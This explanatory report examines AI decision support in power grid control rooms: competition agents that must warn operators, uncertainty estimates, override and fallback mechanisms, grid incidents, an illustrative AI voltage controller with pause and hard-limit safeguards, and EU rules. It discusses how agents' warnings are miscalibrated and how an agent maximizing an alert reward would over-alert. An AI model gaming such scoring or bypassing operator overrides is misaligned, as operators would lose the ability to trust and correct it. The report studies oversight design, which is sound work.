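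Having the final say helps operators most when they have another plan and enough time to use it. The engineer who tested ACAT had both, because he knew how to solve the scenarios without it. An operator who depends on software to balance the grid every 15 minutes may have the same formal right to reject its advice but be unable in practice to do the work by hand.

### What control rooms use in 2026

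AI already affects grid operation through machine-learning forecasts of demand, wind and solar power, which planners and market software use to decide which plants will run. Operators don't approve each forecast as they would a switching action, so a forecasting error can affect the grid long before anyone has to approve a decision.

Tools that recommend actions are much less common. In 2025, Mussi and colleagues, including staff of RTE and TenneT, wrote that grid operators still had limited access to automated assistants. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call GridOptions the first AI-based decision support tool in a transmission company's control room, while TenneT's own researchers call it one of the first.

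Not all AI advice in these studies came from machine learning. The first version of GridOptions relied on exhaustive calculation and optimisation, with machine learning listed as a possible way to speed it up later. This helps oversight because engineers can repeat each step of the search to find out why it produced a plan, which would be harder with a neural network.

| Status | Example | Who decides on grid actions |
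|---|---|---|
| In use | Machine-learning forecasts of demand, wind and sun | Planners, market software and operators, who all use the forecasts |
| In use | GridOptions | Operators choose a plan and carry it out |
| Prototype tested in a simulator | ACAT, with one participant | The participant |
| Research and experiments, as of 2024 | Work at PJM and other grid companies | Not applicable until a company puts a tool into service |
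| Announced or funded | Projects under the US Genesis Mission | Not applicable until a company puts a tool into service |

Grid companies' publications often describe what AI could do. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) states that decision support with machine learning can give operators real-time recommendations and help them decide faster. That claim doesn't establish how much ERCOT's operators use the technology. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents PJM's work as experimentation and lists five needs a company must meet to deploy AI successfully and keep it running.

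ISON's *AI in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from an international network of grid companies, likewise reports that work on automated decision support is at the stage of defining research projects. It also describes tools for building chatbots that answer employees' questions about company policies and desk procedures. Such a chatbot does not control any equipment, but it could still mislead an operator who asks about the wrong procedure during an emergency. AI has advanced a great deal since 2024, so these publications are weak evidence of what the same companies are testing now.

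The Genesis Mission, which the US government launched in November 2025, uses AI to speed up scientific research, including energy research. Funding for a grid project shows that the government considers it promising, but doesn't show whether operators will trust the result or notice its errors. As ACAT showed, a working algorithm can be far from a usable tool.

In April 2026, Koster and colleagues described the tools in grid control rooms as still offering only one-way assistance. The software provides information and recommendations, but operators cannot yet discuss a plan with it to refine the plan. With GridOptions, operators make all the decisions and carry them out. A grid company could have introduced a more autonomous tool since then, but that would be a large step from the tools researchers have studied with operators so far.

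Ordinary automation is taking over decisions faster than AI is. Nordic grid companies used to activate one of their main balancing reserves largely by telephone, but software can now activate it automatically. This doesn't require a neural network, and it moves operators from making each decision to watching the results. A company that applies strict oversight only to products labelled AI could miss the change that affects its operators most.

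## Simulations of AI agents that share control with people

A simulated grid can black out thousands of times without harming anyone, so researchers can let an AI agent (software that chooses and carries out actions itself) run it alone for weeks. They can also replay a week with one change to see whether a blackout still happens. The results depend on what the simulator includes, and few include a person.

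### How the competitions work

The French grid company RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019. Participants submit agents that control a simulated grid in five-minute steps. In recent editions, agents control the grid for a week at a time. Many agents use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions in the simulator, receive rewards or penalties, and gradually favour the actions that earn higher rewards.

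van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) set out the rules in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent sees how all the equipment is connected, how much power each line carries, and what every plant and customer group produces or uses. It can do nothing, rearrange one substation, switch one line, change the output of power plants or, on some grids, use batteries. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, which can start a cascade. The episode ends as soon as any customer group or generator loses its connection.

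Since 2020, some editions of the competitions have included an "opponent", a program that disconnects lines without warning. But the simulator controls voltage and balances supply and demand, so no agent has had to deal with a voltage cascade like the one in Spain. The agents also receive complete readings, whereas FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 did not know which lines had tripped. The competitions mainly test whether an agent can relieve overloaded lines when it knows the state of the grid.

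Some successful agents do not learn. In 2022, the second-placed entry searched a list of 314 substation changes, and the third-placed one tried 1,000 random combinations of line switching and redispatch.

### An agent that must warn before it fails

The 2021 edition added a requirement that the agent warn the operator. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) explain that they did not expect grid companies to deploy fully autonomous agents soon. They wanted an agent that could tell an operator when to take over, so that the operator would not have to watch it constantly. The agent could send a warning at any step, but it had to name one of three areas of the grid when it did.

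The designers used an attention budget in place of a real operator. It limits how often the agent can send warnings. Each warning uses one unit, and the agent cannot send one when less than a full unit is left. At each step without a warning, the budget grows by 1.5/288, or about 0.005, up to a maximum of three. With 288 steps in a day, it takes 16 hours to regain one unit.

An agent that keeps the grid running all week gets a warning score of 100. One that fails without a valid warning gets −200. If it fails after a valid warning, the score is

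S = 100 × F × [1 − ((m − 35)/25)²]

where m is the number of minutes between the warning and the failure. F is 1 if the agent named the right area and about 0.67 if it did not. Warnings in the last ten minutes or more than an hour ahead do not count. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but its published scores fit the squared version.) The warning score makes up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid determines the rest.

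For example, suppose the grid will fail at 12:00 and four agents each start the morning with a full budget:

| Agent | Warnings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Warns too often | 10:00, 10:20 and 10:40 | −200 |
| Warns too late | 11:55 | −200 |
| Warns in time but names the wrong area | 11:40 | 43 |
| Warns at the ideal time and names the right area | 11:25 | 100 |

The first agent detects the danger before the others. But by 11:25 it has regained less than a tenth of a unit, so it cannot repeat its warning when a warning would matter.

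Both mistakes occurred in the competition. In one January scenario, the runner-up sent its last warning 75 minutes before the blackout and then ran out of budget. In a December scenario, the two best agents each warned ten minutes before the end, which was too late.

The scoring gives no credit for the 75-minute warning, though many operators would welcome one because it would leave time to start a gas turbine or arrange help from a neighbouring company. The designers excluded such early warnings because they considered them too unselective, which is a reasonable concern if an agent sends many of them.

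### What the winners' warnings were worth

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 test weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four.

They were much worse at predicting where trouble would occur. Judging by the scores, only one of those nine warnings named the right area, whereas random guessing among three areas would get three right on average. Nine warnings are too few to show that the agents did worse than chance, but an operator who trusted them would usually have started looking in the wrong place.

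Most warnings were also not followed by a blackout. The winning agent sent an average of 0.63 warnings a day and kept the grid running for about 132 simulated days. If the average covers all of those days, it sent roughly 83 warnings, and there were eight blackouts. Some of the other warnings may have been justified, if the agent was in real difficulty and then found a way out. An operator would still have learned that blackouts seldom follow warnings. Marot and colleagues expected irrelevant warnings to damage trust, but their attention budget refills at the same rate whether the last warning was right or wrong.

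Some of the good timing was luck. In two scenarios, both agents sent their last warning close to the ideal time, but they had used up their budgets and would probably have sent another otherwise.

Another experiment suggests that failures become harder to predict as agents improve. Marot and colleagues wrote a simple rule that sends a warning when one line is out of service and another is overloaded. They combined the rule with an agent that never acts and with one that searches for remedies, and ran both through 24 scenarios, each a month long. Neither agent completed any of them. They then improved the rule so that it also simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack.

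| Warning rule | Valid warnings, agent that never acts | Valid warnings, agent that searches for remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Improved | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

If an agent never acts, an overload after a line failure is a reliable sign of danger because it nearly always ends badly. The more capable agent resolves many of these overloads, so the rule wastes its budget on them. The failures that remain have more complicated causes. Bainbridge made a similar point about people, who are left with the cases that the automation could not handle.

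### Alerts, and agents that estimate their own uncertainty

In the 2023 edition, agents had the narrower task of predicting whether they would be unable to cope if the opponent disconnected a certain line within the next hour. According to RTE (2023), these predictions, called alerts, counted for 25% of the score, with 60% for operation and 15% for the use of renewable energy. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), the winning company's own account, gives its agent 61 points for alerts and the runner-up 49. The runner-up did better on both other measures, so it would have won without the alerts.

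The default reward that RTE supplies for training such agents shows how it weighs the two kinds of mistake. It applies after the opponent attacks a line:

| | Grid survives the next hour | Blackout within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Agent had sent an alert | −1 | +2 |
| Agent had not sent an alert | +1 | −10 |

If p is the probability of a blackout after the attack, the agent's average reward is 2p − (1 − p) for sending an alert and (1 − p) − 10p for staying silent. The alert is better when p is above 1/7, or about 14%. An agent that maximizes this reward should therefore send an alert even when it will probably avoid a blackout. An alert about a line that the opponent never attacks carries no penalty, so the agent can leave it on for hours. Operators could not take over every time an alert appeared, so they would have to read the alerts as a list of weak points, much as they read contingency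 analysis.

Other researchers have trained separate software to predict an agent's failures. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, used about 40,000 data points from the failures of three agents. In 87% of cases, their model correctly classified whether the grid would survive. If failures are rare, most of its warnings could still be false. For example, if 1% of situations lead to failure and the model is right 87% of the time whether or not a failure is coming, only about 6% of its warnings would come before a real failure.

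An agent can also estimate how uncertain its own predictions are. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reports that the AI4REALNET project has worked on two methods. Evidential networks are neural networks that estimate how much evidence supports a prediction, so an unfamiliar situation should produce a low value. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin. For example, engineers could take 99 past forecasts of a line's loading and rank them, from smallest to largest, by how far the actual loading exceeded the forecast. If the 90th value is six percentage points and the new forecast is 92%, the actual loading should stay at or below 98% with a probability of at least 90%. An agent could hand control to a person whenever this upper limit exceeds 100%.

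The guarantee holds only if the new situation resembles past ones. A storm that takes out an unusual combination of lines breaks that assumption, and operators most need a reliable warning during such a storm.

In February 2026, AI4REALNET (2026) presented AINETUS, a software platform whose AI assistant combines several agents with an alarm function. The open-source foundation LF Energy describes uncertainty estimates as a core part of AINETUS and lists voltage control among its planned uses. The assistant is also meant to alert operators when it has too little data to act by itself, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. Such an alert could help when a meter reading is missing, but it would help less when a wrong reading looks normal, because the agent would have no sign of the error. These sources describe the platform's goals and components but do not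 show how often operators take over successfully.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) uses a shield, a separate check that enforces safety limits while the agent is running, regardless of what the agent has learned. A shield can work within a single time step, so it suits decisions that must be made too quickly for a person. But it can only stop actions that its model classifies as dangerous.

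### RAND's simulations of many AI users

In the competitions, one agent runs the whole grid. RAND, an American research organisation, studied what happens when many companies on the same grid adopt AI separately (Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*). The paper uses "operators" to mean power producers and load aggregators, which manage the demand of groups of customers, and its model includes no control-room staff.

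In each round, one company chooses how much power to produce or use. The model then calculates the welfare of the whole system:

welfare = benefit of consumption − cost of generation − λ × |power mismatch|

The mismatch is the gap between generation and demand, including losses. λ is large, so even a modest mismatch has a large effect. Each company picks an option with a probability proportional to exp(T × u), where u is its own payoff and T determines how strongly it prefers the best option. It usually chooses well but occasionally chooses badly.

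Tapia and colleagues gave the AI users one of four advantages at a time: considering every possible option, deciding more often, losing contact with the network less often, or choosing the best option more reliably. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds each for every advantage under each of seven patterns of adoption, for a total of 1,400 simulations.

Only the first advantage caused trouble. With a few AI users, welfare rose close to its maximum and stayed there. As their number grew, welfare fell to a much lower level in more of the runs. The proposed explanation is that companies without AI could only move a short way from their current output or demand, so their mistakes were small, while an AI user could move anywhere in its full range, so its mistakes could be large. If one company cuts its output by 50 MW by mistake and the others can each add only 5 MW per turn, it takes ten good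 turns to make up the loss, and another mistake may happen before then.

Accumulated risk alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose that each time an AI user makes a decision, it has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake too large to repair. About 10% of runs will include such a mistake if AI users take 100 of the 1,000 turns, and about 63% will if they take all 1,000. Welfare would then fall more often as adoption grew, even if the AI users never confused anyone.

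In RAND's model, companies without AI differ from AI users only in having fewer options. RAND's popular summary of the study says these companies "struggled to make sense" of the AI users' moves, but the model does not simulate confusion. RAND adapted an older model in which every company behaves as the AI users do, and restricted the companies without AI. It could not fully reproduce the older model's results, and some runs fell to the lower level before it had introduced any difference between companies.

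The study is a working paper without formal peer review. Its simulations include no overloaded lines or cascades, and no grid company that could correct a mismatch, although Tapia and colleagues acknowledge that a central authority might be able to. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight or keeping AI away from critical positions. The simulations cannot support the first recommendation, because they include no human oversight. They give better support for limiting how far a single decision can move the grid, as the 300 MW cap does in the earlier example of a pre-approved rule. However, when the researchers restricted the AI users to small steps too, the system was stable but its welfare was about 60 times as far below zero as it was with only a few unrestricted AI users.

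### Nobody has to act on the warnings

In the 2021 competition, a warning had no effect on the grid. The simulation continued until the blackout, and the agent received its points as if an operator could have used the time. It is unclear whether an operator could have, because the winning agent warned only after it had searched sequences of up to four actions and found no remedy. A person might not find one within 35 minutes either.

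A real operator has options that the agent lacks, such as calling a neighbouring company or cutting off some customers. The competition counts the loss of any customer group as complete failure, so it cannot represent load shedding that saves the rest of the grid, as ERCOT's did in 2021.

The operator might also take over a grid in an unfamiliar state. In the January scenario, the runner-up made a long series of changes after its last warning and shifted the substations far from their usual arrangement before it failed. An operator taking over then would first have to work out what the agent had done, so diagnosis would take longer. The score does not penalise an agent for leaving the grid in a confusing state.

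Simulations in this field mostly do not include human supervision yet. *RL2Grid* (2025), a newer set of test problems for grid agents, lists it as a direction for future research. The existing simulators would make a first test fairly easy. Researchers could pause a scenario when the agent gives a warning and hand it to an operator. In a comparison group, they would hand over the same scenario later, when the first line trips. If operators saved the grid in 60% of cases with the warning and 30% without it, about 42 takeovers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would need more takeovers if each operator handled several, because one person's results tend to be alike.

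## Override mechanisms: how they are built and how they fail

Stopping a factory robot usually prevents further harm, but a power grid has no equivalent safe state. After a grid's controller stops, customers keep drawing power and every switch stays where the controller left it. For example, a controller might connect all of a region's shunt reactors by 3 a.m. to lower the voltage, which is high because demand is low. If an operator then stops the controller because it is behaving oddly, the reactors will still be lowering the voltage at 7 a.m., when rising demand has already reduced it.

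An override therefore has to take control away from the automation and give it to something else. The arrangement that takes over is called the fallback state. The equipment can hold its last position, move to a preset one, or be controlled by a simpler program or a person.

Operators can also change the grid so that it no longer needs the automation. WECC's *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* (2021) describes this fallback for remedial action schemes. (WECC, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, oversees grid reliability in western North America.) If no fully working scheme is available, the grid company lowers the permitted flows until the grid could safely lose a line without the scheme. It can run the grid this way indefinitely, but the grid carries less power. Holding the last position has no drawback at first but may be safe for only a few minutes.

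### The main forms of override

The times in this table are rough, typical values.

| Form | Grid example | Time needed | Fallback state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | A proposed switching plan | Seconds to minutes | The grid stays as it is |
| Disarming a remedial action scheme | A scheme that trips wind farms when a line fails | Seconds, plus the time to make the grid safe without it | Lower flows |
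| Switching generation control to manual | An operator takes over from automatic generation control | Seconds | Plants hold their last target until the operator changes it |
| Hard limit | A cap on how many megawatts software may move | Milliseconds | The equipment ignores the command |
| Time limit with a default | A proposal that lapses after two minutes | The chosen limit | Whatever the default specifies |
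| Separate backup control | A second server or control room | Seconds for a server, often an hour for people | The same work continues elsewhere |
| Manual switching at the substation | A crew operates a breaker | Minutes to hours | Crews follow instructions by telephone |

When an action needs prior approval, the software stores a proposal, an operator accepts it, and the software sends the command. Apart from careless checking, the usual problem is that the grid changes before the operator accepts the proposal. At the busiest point before the Spanish blackout, operators took one switching action every 25 seconds, so a proposal that waited two minutes for approval would have been about five actions out of date. The software should therefore repeat its calculation on approval and withdraw the proposal if the result has changed.

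Switching generation control to manual can make a plant's output jump. If automatic control has set a plant to 430 MW and the manual setting still holds 380 MW from the morning, the switch cuts 50 MW at once. To prevent this, the manual setting has to follow the automatic one continuously. The return to automatic is harder. A common type of controller calculates the target as

u = K × e + I

where u is the plant's target, e is the remaining shortfall, K determines how strongly the controller reacts to it, and I is a stored term that keeps growing while the shortfall lasts. Suppose the operator has raised the plant to 450 MW, the shortfall is 20 MW and K is 0.5. The software should set I to 440, so that the first automatic target is also 450 MW. If it had instead kept adding 1% of the shortfall to I every second during ten minutes of manual control, I would have grown by 120 MW, and the plant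 would receive a sudden order that nobody intended.

The operator also has to start dispatching immediately. If evening demand rises by 50 MW a minute, plants that hold their last targets fall 500 MW behind in ten minutes and 1,500 MW behind in 30 minutes. Under ERCOT's procedures for shift supervisors (ERCOT, 2026), the loss of remote control over generators may count as a reportable event after 30 minutes.

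A hard limit works fastest because a program only has to compare each command with a permitted range. Engineers often limit each command but not the total, so a cap of 10 MW per command still allows 300 MW in 30 commands. A limit can also block the right action in an emergency that its designers did not expect.

A time limit needs a default, which can be to act or to hold. Let q be the probability that the proposed action is wrong, C_A the harm a wrong action does, and C_H the harm of holding when the action was right. Acting is the better default if

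q × C_A < (1 − q) × C_H

If 5% of proposals are wrong, carrying out an unanswered proposal is better than holding it as long as a wrong action does less than 19 times as much harm as failing to take a correct one. But operators are most likely to leave a proposal unanswered when they are busy with an emergency, and the software may also be less reliable then. If 15% of the unanswered proposals are wrong, the threshold drops from 19 times to just below six.

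Separate backup control protects against broken equipment. WECC describes large schemes in which three processors vote and two must agree, with a second set of three as a backup. If each processor is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of the three are wrong at the same time about 0.03% of the time. Voting does not help if all three run the same faulty program, as FirstEnergy's main and backup servers did in 2003.

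Manual switching at the substation depends least on software, but someone has to be there. On 13 November 2025, the grid company PacifiCorp postponed a job in Wyoming from 8 a.m. to noon because no crew would be at one of the substations before then, according to WECC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026). When it went ahead with the job that afternoon, about 250,000 customers lost power.

### Disarming a scheme in Wyoming

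A remedial action scheme acts only while it is armed. Software or an operator arms it when the grid is so heavily loaded that losing a certain line would be dangerous. For manual arming, WECC recommends that software alert operators when to arm the scheme, and it suggests a lookup table as a backup. A scheme that prevents instability usually has less than a second to act, so an operator must arm it before the line fails.

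PacifiCorp's scheme protected two 500 kV lines that carry wind and other power out of eastern Wyoming. If either line failed, the scheme would trip wind farms. Before taking one of the lines out of service for planned work, operators raised the scheme's arming threshold above the actual flow so it would not trip wind farms during the switching. PacifiCorp's operating manual allowed this.

The fallback was to reduce wind generation beforehand. To find out how much to reduce it, the operators ran contingency analysis with the scheme disarmed. The analysis raised no alarm, so they left the wind farms at full output. It had calculated a voltage of 450 kV at one end of the line, which would normally count as a violation, but the company had never enabled the alarm for that equipment after commissioning it in 2020. The 450 kV figure was also too optimistic, because 43% of the modelled generators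 could supply more reactive power than the real machines.

Two reliability coordinators could have noticed the problem. RC West's display showed the scheme's status as a small box that changed from solid to empty, without an alarm, and PacifiCorp did not call RC West to say that it had changed the threshold. RC West's analysis did show low voltages, but its operators doubted the results because contingency analysis had failed to find a solution about 64 times in that area over the previous two months, and closer study had found no real danger. The other coordinator, SPP, could not see the scheme's status. Its model treated the scheme as armed and showed no problem.

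At 12:43 a PacifiCorp operator opened the breaker. Voltage at the substation fell to 28% of normal in about a third of a second, and relays tripped the other 500 kV line. Within 0.62 seconds of the operator's action, north-east Wyoming and part of South Dakota had separated from the western grid. Some customers waited nine and a half hours for power.

SPP's result suggests that an armed scheme might well have prevented the collapse. Operators could also have prevented it by reducing wind generation before taking the line out of service, and they had the time and authority to do so that morning. But after they disarmed the scheme, their software did not warn them that the grid was unsafe without it, so they took the line out with the wind farms still at full output.

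### Protection disabled in Florida

On 26 February 2008, an engineer from Florida Power & Light (FPL) went to a substation in western Miami to examine a faulty switch that connected a shunt reactor to the grid. On two of the three previous days, operators had tried to open the switch, but a relay had tripped a breaker instead. FRCC (2008), the council that coordinates Florida's grid companies, reports that the engineer wanted to time the switch as it opened. To do this, he disabled the local protection relays and the backup that acts if a breaker fails to open.

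The equipment stayed live for about 37 minutes without its main or backup protection, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2009). The engineer told an operator that he had disabled the main protection, but the operator later said he had not understood this. The engineer did not mention the backup. The supervising operator heard nothing about it, and his screen did not show it.

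A gauge wrongly indicated that the switch contained enough insulating gas, and the switch's internal contacts had fused shut. When the operator opened the switch at the engineer's request, an arc formed, burned for 17 to 19 seconds and spread to neighbouring equipment, where it caused a short circuit. Local relays normally clear such a fault within a fraction of a second. Because those relays were disabled, relays at other substations had to clear the fault, which took 1.7 seconds.

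The remote relays were the fallback state, and they worked as designed, but they were too slow to keep the fault local. Generators across southern Florida sped up and then slowed down, and the grid lost 4,300 MW of generation and 3,650 MW of load. About 950,000 customer accounts lost power, all for less than three hours. FRCC found that automatic load shedding, which accounted for about 2,300 MW of the lost load, appears to have stopped the disturbance from spreading further.

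The engineer had broken FPL's documented maintenance practice. FRCC also found that the company had no adequate procedure for approving or refusing what he did. Better monitoring would have been only a partial solution, because engineers disable relays with physical test switches, and FRCC knew of no practical way to monitor every circuit that contains them. The control room therefore relies on staff to report such changes and to understand the reports.

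In both Florida and Wyoming, people turned off a safeguard for a sensible reason. Engineering reviews concentrate instead on component failures and false operations. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) requires reliability coordinators to review a scheme before a company puts it into service or changes how it functions. Most schemes must still protect the grid if a single component breaks, and a false operation must not start a cascade. A temporary change to an arming threshold can disable every component of the scheme at once, but it does not obviously count as a change that requires review.

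### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the remote controls of Ukrainian distribution companies and disconnected substations. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, attributes the attack to the Russian state. The attack affected three companies and about 225,000 customers, according to an official statement quoted in Tripwire's *U.S. ICS-CERT Confirms Cyber Intrusions Behind Ukraine Power Outages* (2016).

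During the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, operators could no longer rely on their control systems, so a stop button on the same screens would have been useless. *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, an entry in a legal database run by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre, reports that staff had to restore the substations on site and put the control centre into manual mode. The attackers had also blocked the telephone line for customers, so the operators lost a source of information about where the power was out.

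*Hackers Infiltrated Ukrainian Power Grid Months Before Cyber-Attack* (eWeek, 2016) reports that the attack affected about 27 substations and that supply returned within a few hours. Restoring supply that quickly required enough field crews. If each visit took an hour, including the drive, nine crews could visit 27 substations in three hours, while three crews would need nine hours. A grid company that cuts its field staff because remote control works so well therefore weakens its last override, even if its software stays the same.

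The companies also had to sustain manual control. Tripwire reported that they were still operating under constraints some weeks after the attack. A fallback that needs a person at every important substation can restore supply in an evening, but a company may not have enough staff to keep it running for months.

In December 2016, Ukraine's transmission company lost supply to part of Kyiv in another suspected attack. Its director said staff switched to manual mode, began restoring power after 30 minutes and finished after 75, in a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *A new Ukraine power outage may have been caused by hackers*. In both years, the wider grid was still running, so crews could reconnect customers to it. After a total collapse, as in Spain and Portugal, they would have had to restart the grid first.

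### Questions a designer has to answer

An override should share as little as possible with the automation it overrides. Suppose an override fails 1% of the time for reasons unrelated to the controller's failure. If one controller failure in ten comes from a shared power supply or network that also disables the override, the override will be unavailable in about 11% of controller failures. In August 2017, a single wrong setting on one company's grid made a relay trip a healthy 500 kV line and also stopped the remedial action scheme from responding properly to its loss. NERC's *Incorrect Field Modification and RAS Operation Lead to Partial System Collapse* (2018) reports that a large part of the company's grid then separated from the rest.

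Two communication channels may also share a weak point. In one case summarised in NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide*, a single break cut both analog and digital communications with remote substations for eleven and a half hours. WECC recommends routing redundant channels separately where practical. It also says that separating remedial action schemes from protection relays can make the schemes significantly more secure.

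Everyone whose decisions depend on an override's status must be able to see it. An automatically armed scheme can be in service but unarmed, so it needs a separate indicator for each state. WECC lists the two states separately for this reason. The Wyoming case shows that a change in status also needs an alarm, at least when the change removes protection, and that neighbouring control rooms need to receive the alarm.

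Temporary overrides are easy to forget. In 2003, an analyst went to lunch without turning the state estimator's trigger back on. An expiry time prevents this. If the engineer in Miami had needed to renew his permission after 30 minutes, he would have had to speak to the control room about seven minutes before the fault, assuming the fault came at the end of the 37 minutes. He might simply have renewed it, but someone could have asked what he had turned off.

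What should happen when an override expires depends on its type. A disarmed safeguard can often rearm itself after a warning. A lock that a crew has placed on equipment must never expire, because someone may still be working on that equipment. For a paused AI controller, alerting the operator to decide whether to restart it is safer than restarting it automatically, which could surprise an operator in the middle of a switching sequence.

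Designers also need to decide who may use each override. In Miami, one person could remove two layers of protection without anyone's consent. A reasonable rule requires a second person to disable protection or resume automatic control, but lets any operator on shift pause the controller, because there may not be time to find a colleague when it malfunctions. Intruders can also use an operator's controls, as they did in Ukraine. Hard limits at the substation help because they apply to every remote command, whoever sends it.

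Finally, operators have to practise switching to manual control. NERC requires companies to test most remedial action schemes at least every six years, and those with limited impact at least every twelve. These tests check the equipment. If a control room has five shift crews and only one is on duty for each test, a crew would take part in a six-yearly test once every 30 years on average. ERCOT tests its rarely used telephone and other communication links every month, and a similar interval would suit practice in switching to manual control.

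### An illustrative design for an AI voltage controller

The following illustrative design combines these answers. Its settings are invented, and a grid company would need detailed studies before using it. An AI controller switches ten shunt reactors, two at each of five substations on a 400 kV grid. To keep the arithmetic simple, voltage is the same at all five substations, and each reactor lowers it by 4 kV. The aim is to keep voltage below 420 kV without the slow manual switching that failed in Spain.

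The AI plans ahead and chooses which reactor to use. A separate device at each substation follows a fixed rule and connects reactors if the voltage becomes dangerously high. The device uses its own meters and works without the AI or the control room.

| Situation | Response | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage is above 412 kV or below 396 kV for ten seconds | The AI switches one reactor by itself, at most one a minute | No answer needed |
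| Connecting another reactor would leave fewer than four in reserve | The AI asks for approval | The proposal lapses after two minutes, and the reactor stays disconnected |
| Two of a substation's three meters read above 420 kV for one to two seconds | The fixed rule connects a reactor | No answer needed |
| Readings disagree, or voltage does not respond to switching | The AI stops and raises an alarm | Reactors hold their positions, and the fixed rule stays armed |
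| A crew has locked a reactor | The AI and the fixed rule cannot switch it | The lock stays until the crew removes it |

The gap between 396 and 412 kV is four times the voltage change from one reactor, so the AI does not connect a reactor and then immediately disconnect it. The fixed rule's delay differs slightly between substations so that they do not all respond at once. The default for an unanswered proposal is to hold, because the fixed rule can still use the reserve if the voltage keeps rising.

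Any operator can pause the AI with a switch that doesn't depend on the AI's software. Each substation receives a separate permission signal and ignores the AI's commands if that signal stops for ten seconds. Pausing cancels all open proposals and leaves the reactors in their current positions. The screen then shows the position of each reactor, the AI's last ten actions and the remaining reserve, so the operator can take over without reconstructing them. After an hour, an alarm prompts the operator to decide whether to continue in manual.

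Only the shift supervisor can return control to the AI. For the first ten minutes, the AI only displays the actions it would take, starting from the reactors' current positions. The supervisor can also disarm the fixed rule, but only after arranging for a power plant to control the voltage instead. The rule rearms itself after 30 minutes unless the supervisor renews the order, and neighbouring control rooms receive an alarm when the rule's status changes. Each crew runs the reactors by hand for an hour every month.

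In North America, neither part of this design would normally count as a remedial action scheme. The official definition, which WECC reproduces, excludes controllers that switch reactors to regulate voltage in place of an operator, and controllers that act only on measurements at their own substation. So the company would have to decide for itself to apply similar reviews and tests.

### Testing the design

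Suppose four reactors are connected, six are in reserve, and the voltage starts to rise from 410 kV at the rate EPRI found in Spain, 15 kV in 30 seconds. It passes 412 kV after four seconds. The AI waits ten seconds and connects a reactor, which lowers the voltage from 417 to 413 kV. The AI isn't allowed to switch again for a minute, so the voltage keeps rising and reaches 420 kV 28 seconds after the start. The fixed rule connects another reactor a second later. When the rise ends at 30 seconds, the voltage is 417 kV, compared with 425 kV without the two extra reactors. Four reactors are still in reserve, so the AI asks the operator for approval to connect another. If the operator is too busy to answer, the voltage stays at 417 kV, which is acceptable.

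If the voltage keeps rising at the same rate, the fixed rule connects another reactor about every eight seconds and has none left after roughly a minute. The voltage reaches 435 kV, where plants may begin to disconnect, after 98 seconds, compared with 50 seconds without any switching. The extra 48 seconds are too few for an operator to diagnose the problem and start a plant. Preventing a cascade like Spain's would require more reactors, or power plants that control voltage automatically.

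A false measurement tests other parts of the design. If one meter reads 424 kV and the other two at the substation read 404 kV, the fixed rule does nothing and the AI raises an alarm. A wrong scale factor that affects all three meters is more dangerous. If they read 5% too high, a true voltage of 405 kV appears as 425 kV, and the fixed rule connects both of the substation's reactors. The true voltage falls to 397 kV, which is low but safe, and the rule can't lower it further because the substation has no more reactors to connect. Meanwhile, the AI compares the substation with the other four, finds the disagreement and stops.

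Frozen data could mislead the AI about all five substations. Suppose its voltage reading is stuck at 395 kV while the true voltage is 410 kV. After ten seconds it disconnects a reactor, which raises the true voltage to 414 kV. Its reading doesn't rise by the predicted 4 kV, so it stops after this one mistake. The unchanged reading could mean either that the data has frozen or that the switch has failed to open, as in Miami, so a person has to check both. The local meters still work, and the fixed rule would act at 420 kV.

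False readings that change plausibly after each switching action would pass these checks. An operator would need evidence from outside the system to discover them, such as a call from power plant staff reporting that the plant's voltage is much higher than the control room's screen shows.

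## What the rules require of human oversight

A grid company could build a controller like this one, with the same safeguards, even if no law required them. Laws and standards determine who must be able to stop the controller, what training that person needs and who is liable if something goes wrong. A company can follow all of these rules while its operators still miss faulty advice, so compliance is not evidence that oversight works.

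### When EU law treats grid software as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including use as a safety component in managing and operating electricity supply.

In July 2026 the EU changed its definition of a safety component. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new text. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

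The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, take a narrow view. The software must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Its user must also be a company that a member state has identified as a critical entity, one that provides an essential service. The draft gives these examples for electricity:

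| What the software does | High-risk? | Reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Detects anomalies that an operator then checks | No | It only enriches the operator's decision |
| Warns the control room of a coming outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator acts |
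| Forecasts demand | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecasts imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to harm, though errors can affect grid stability |

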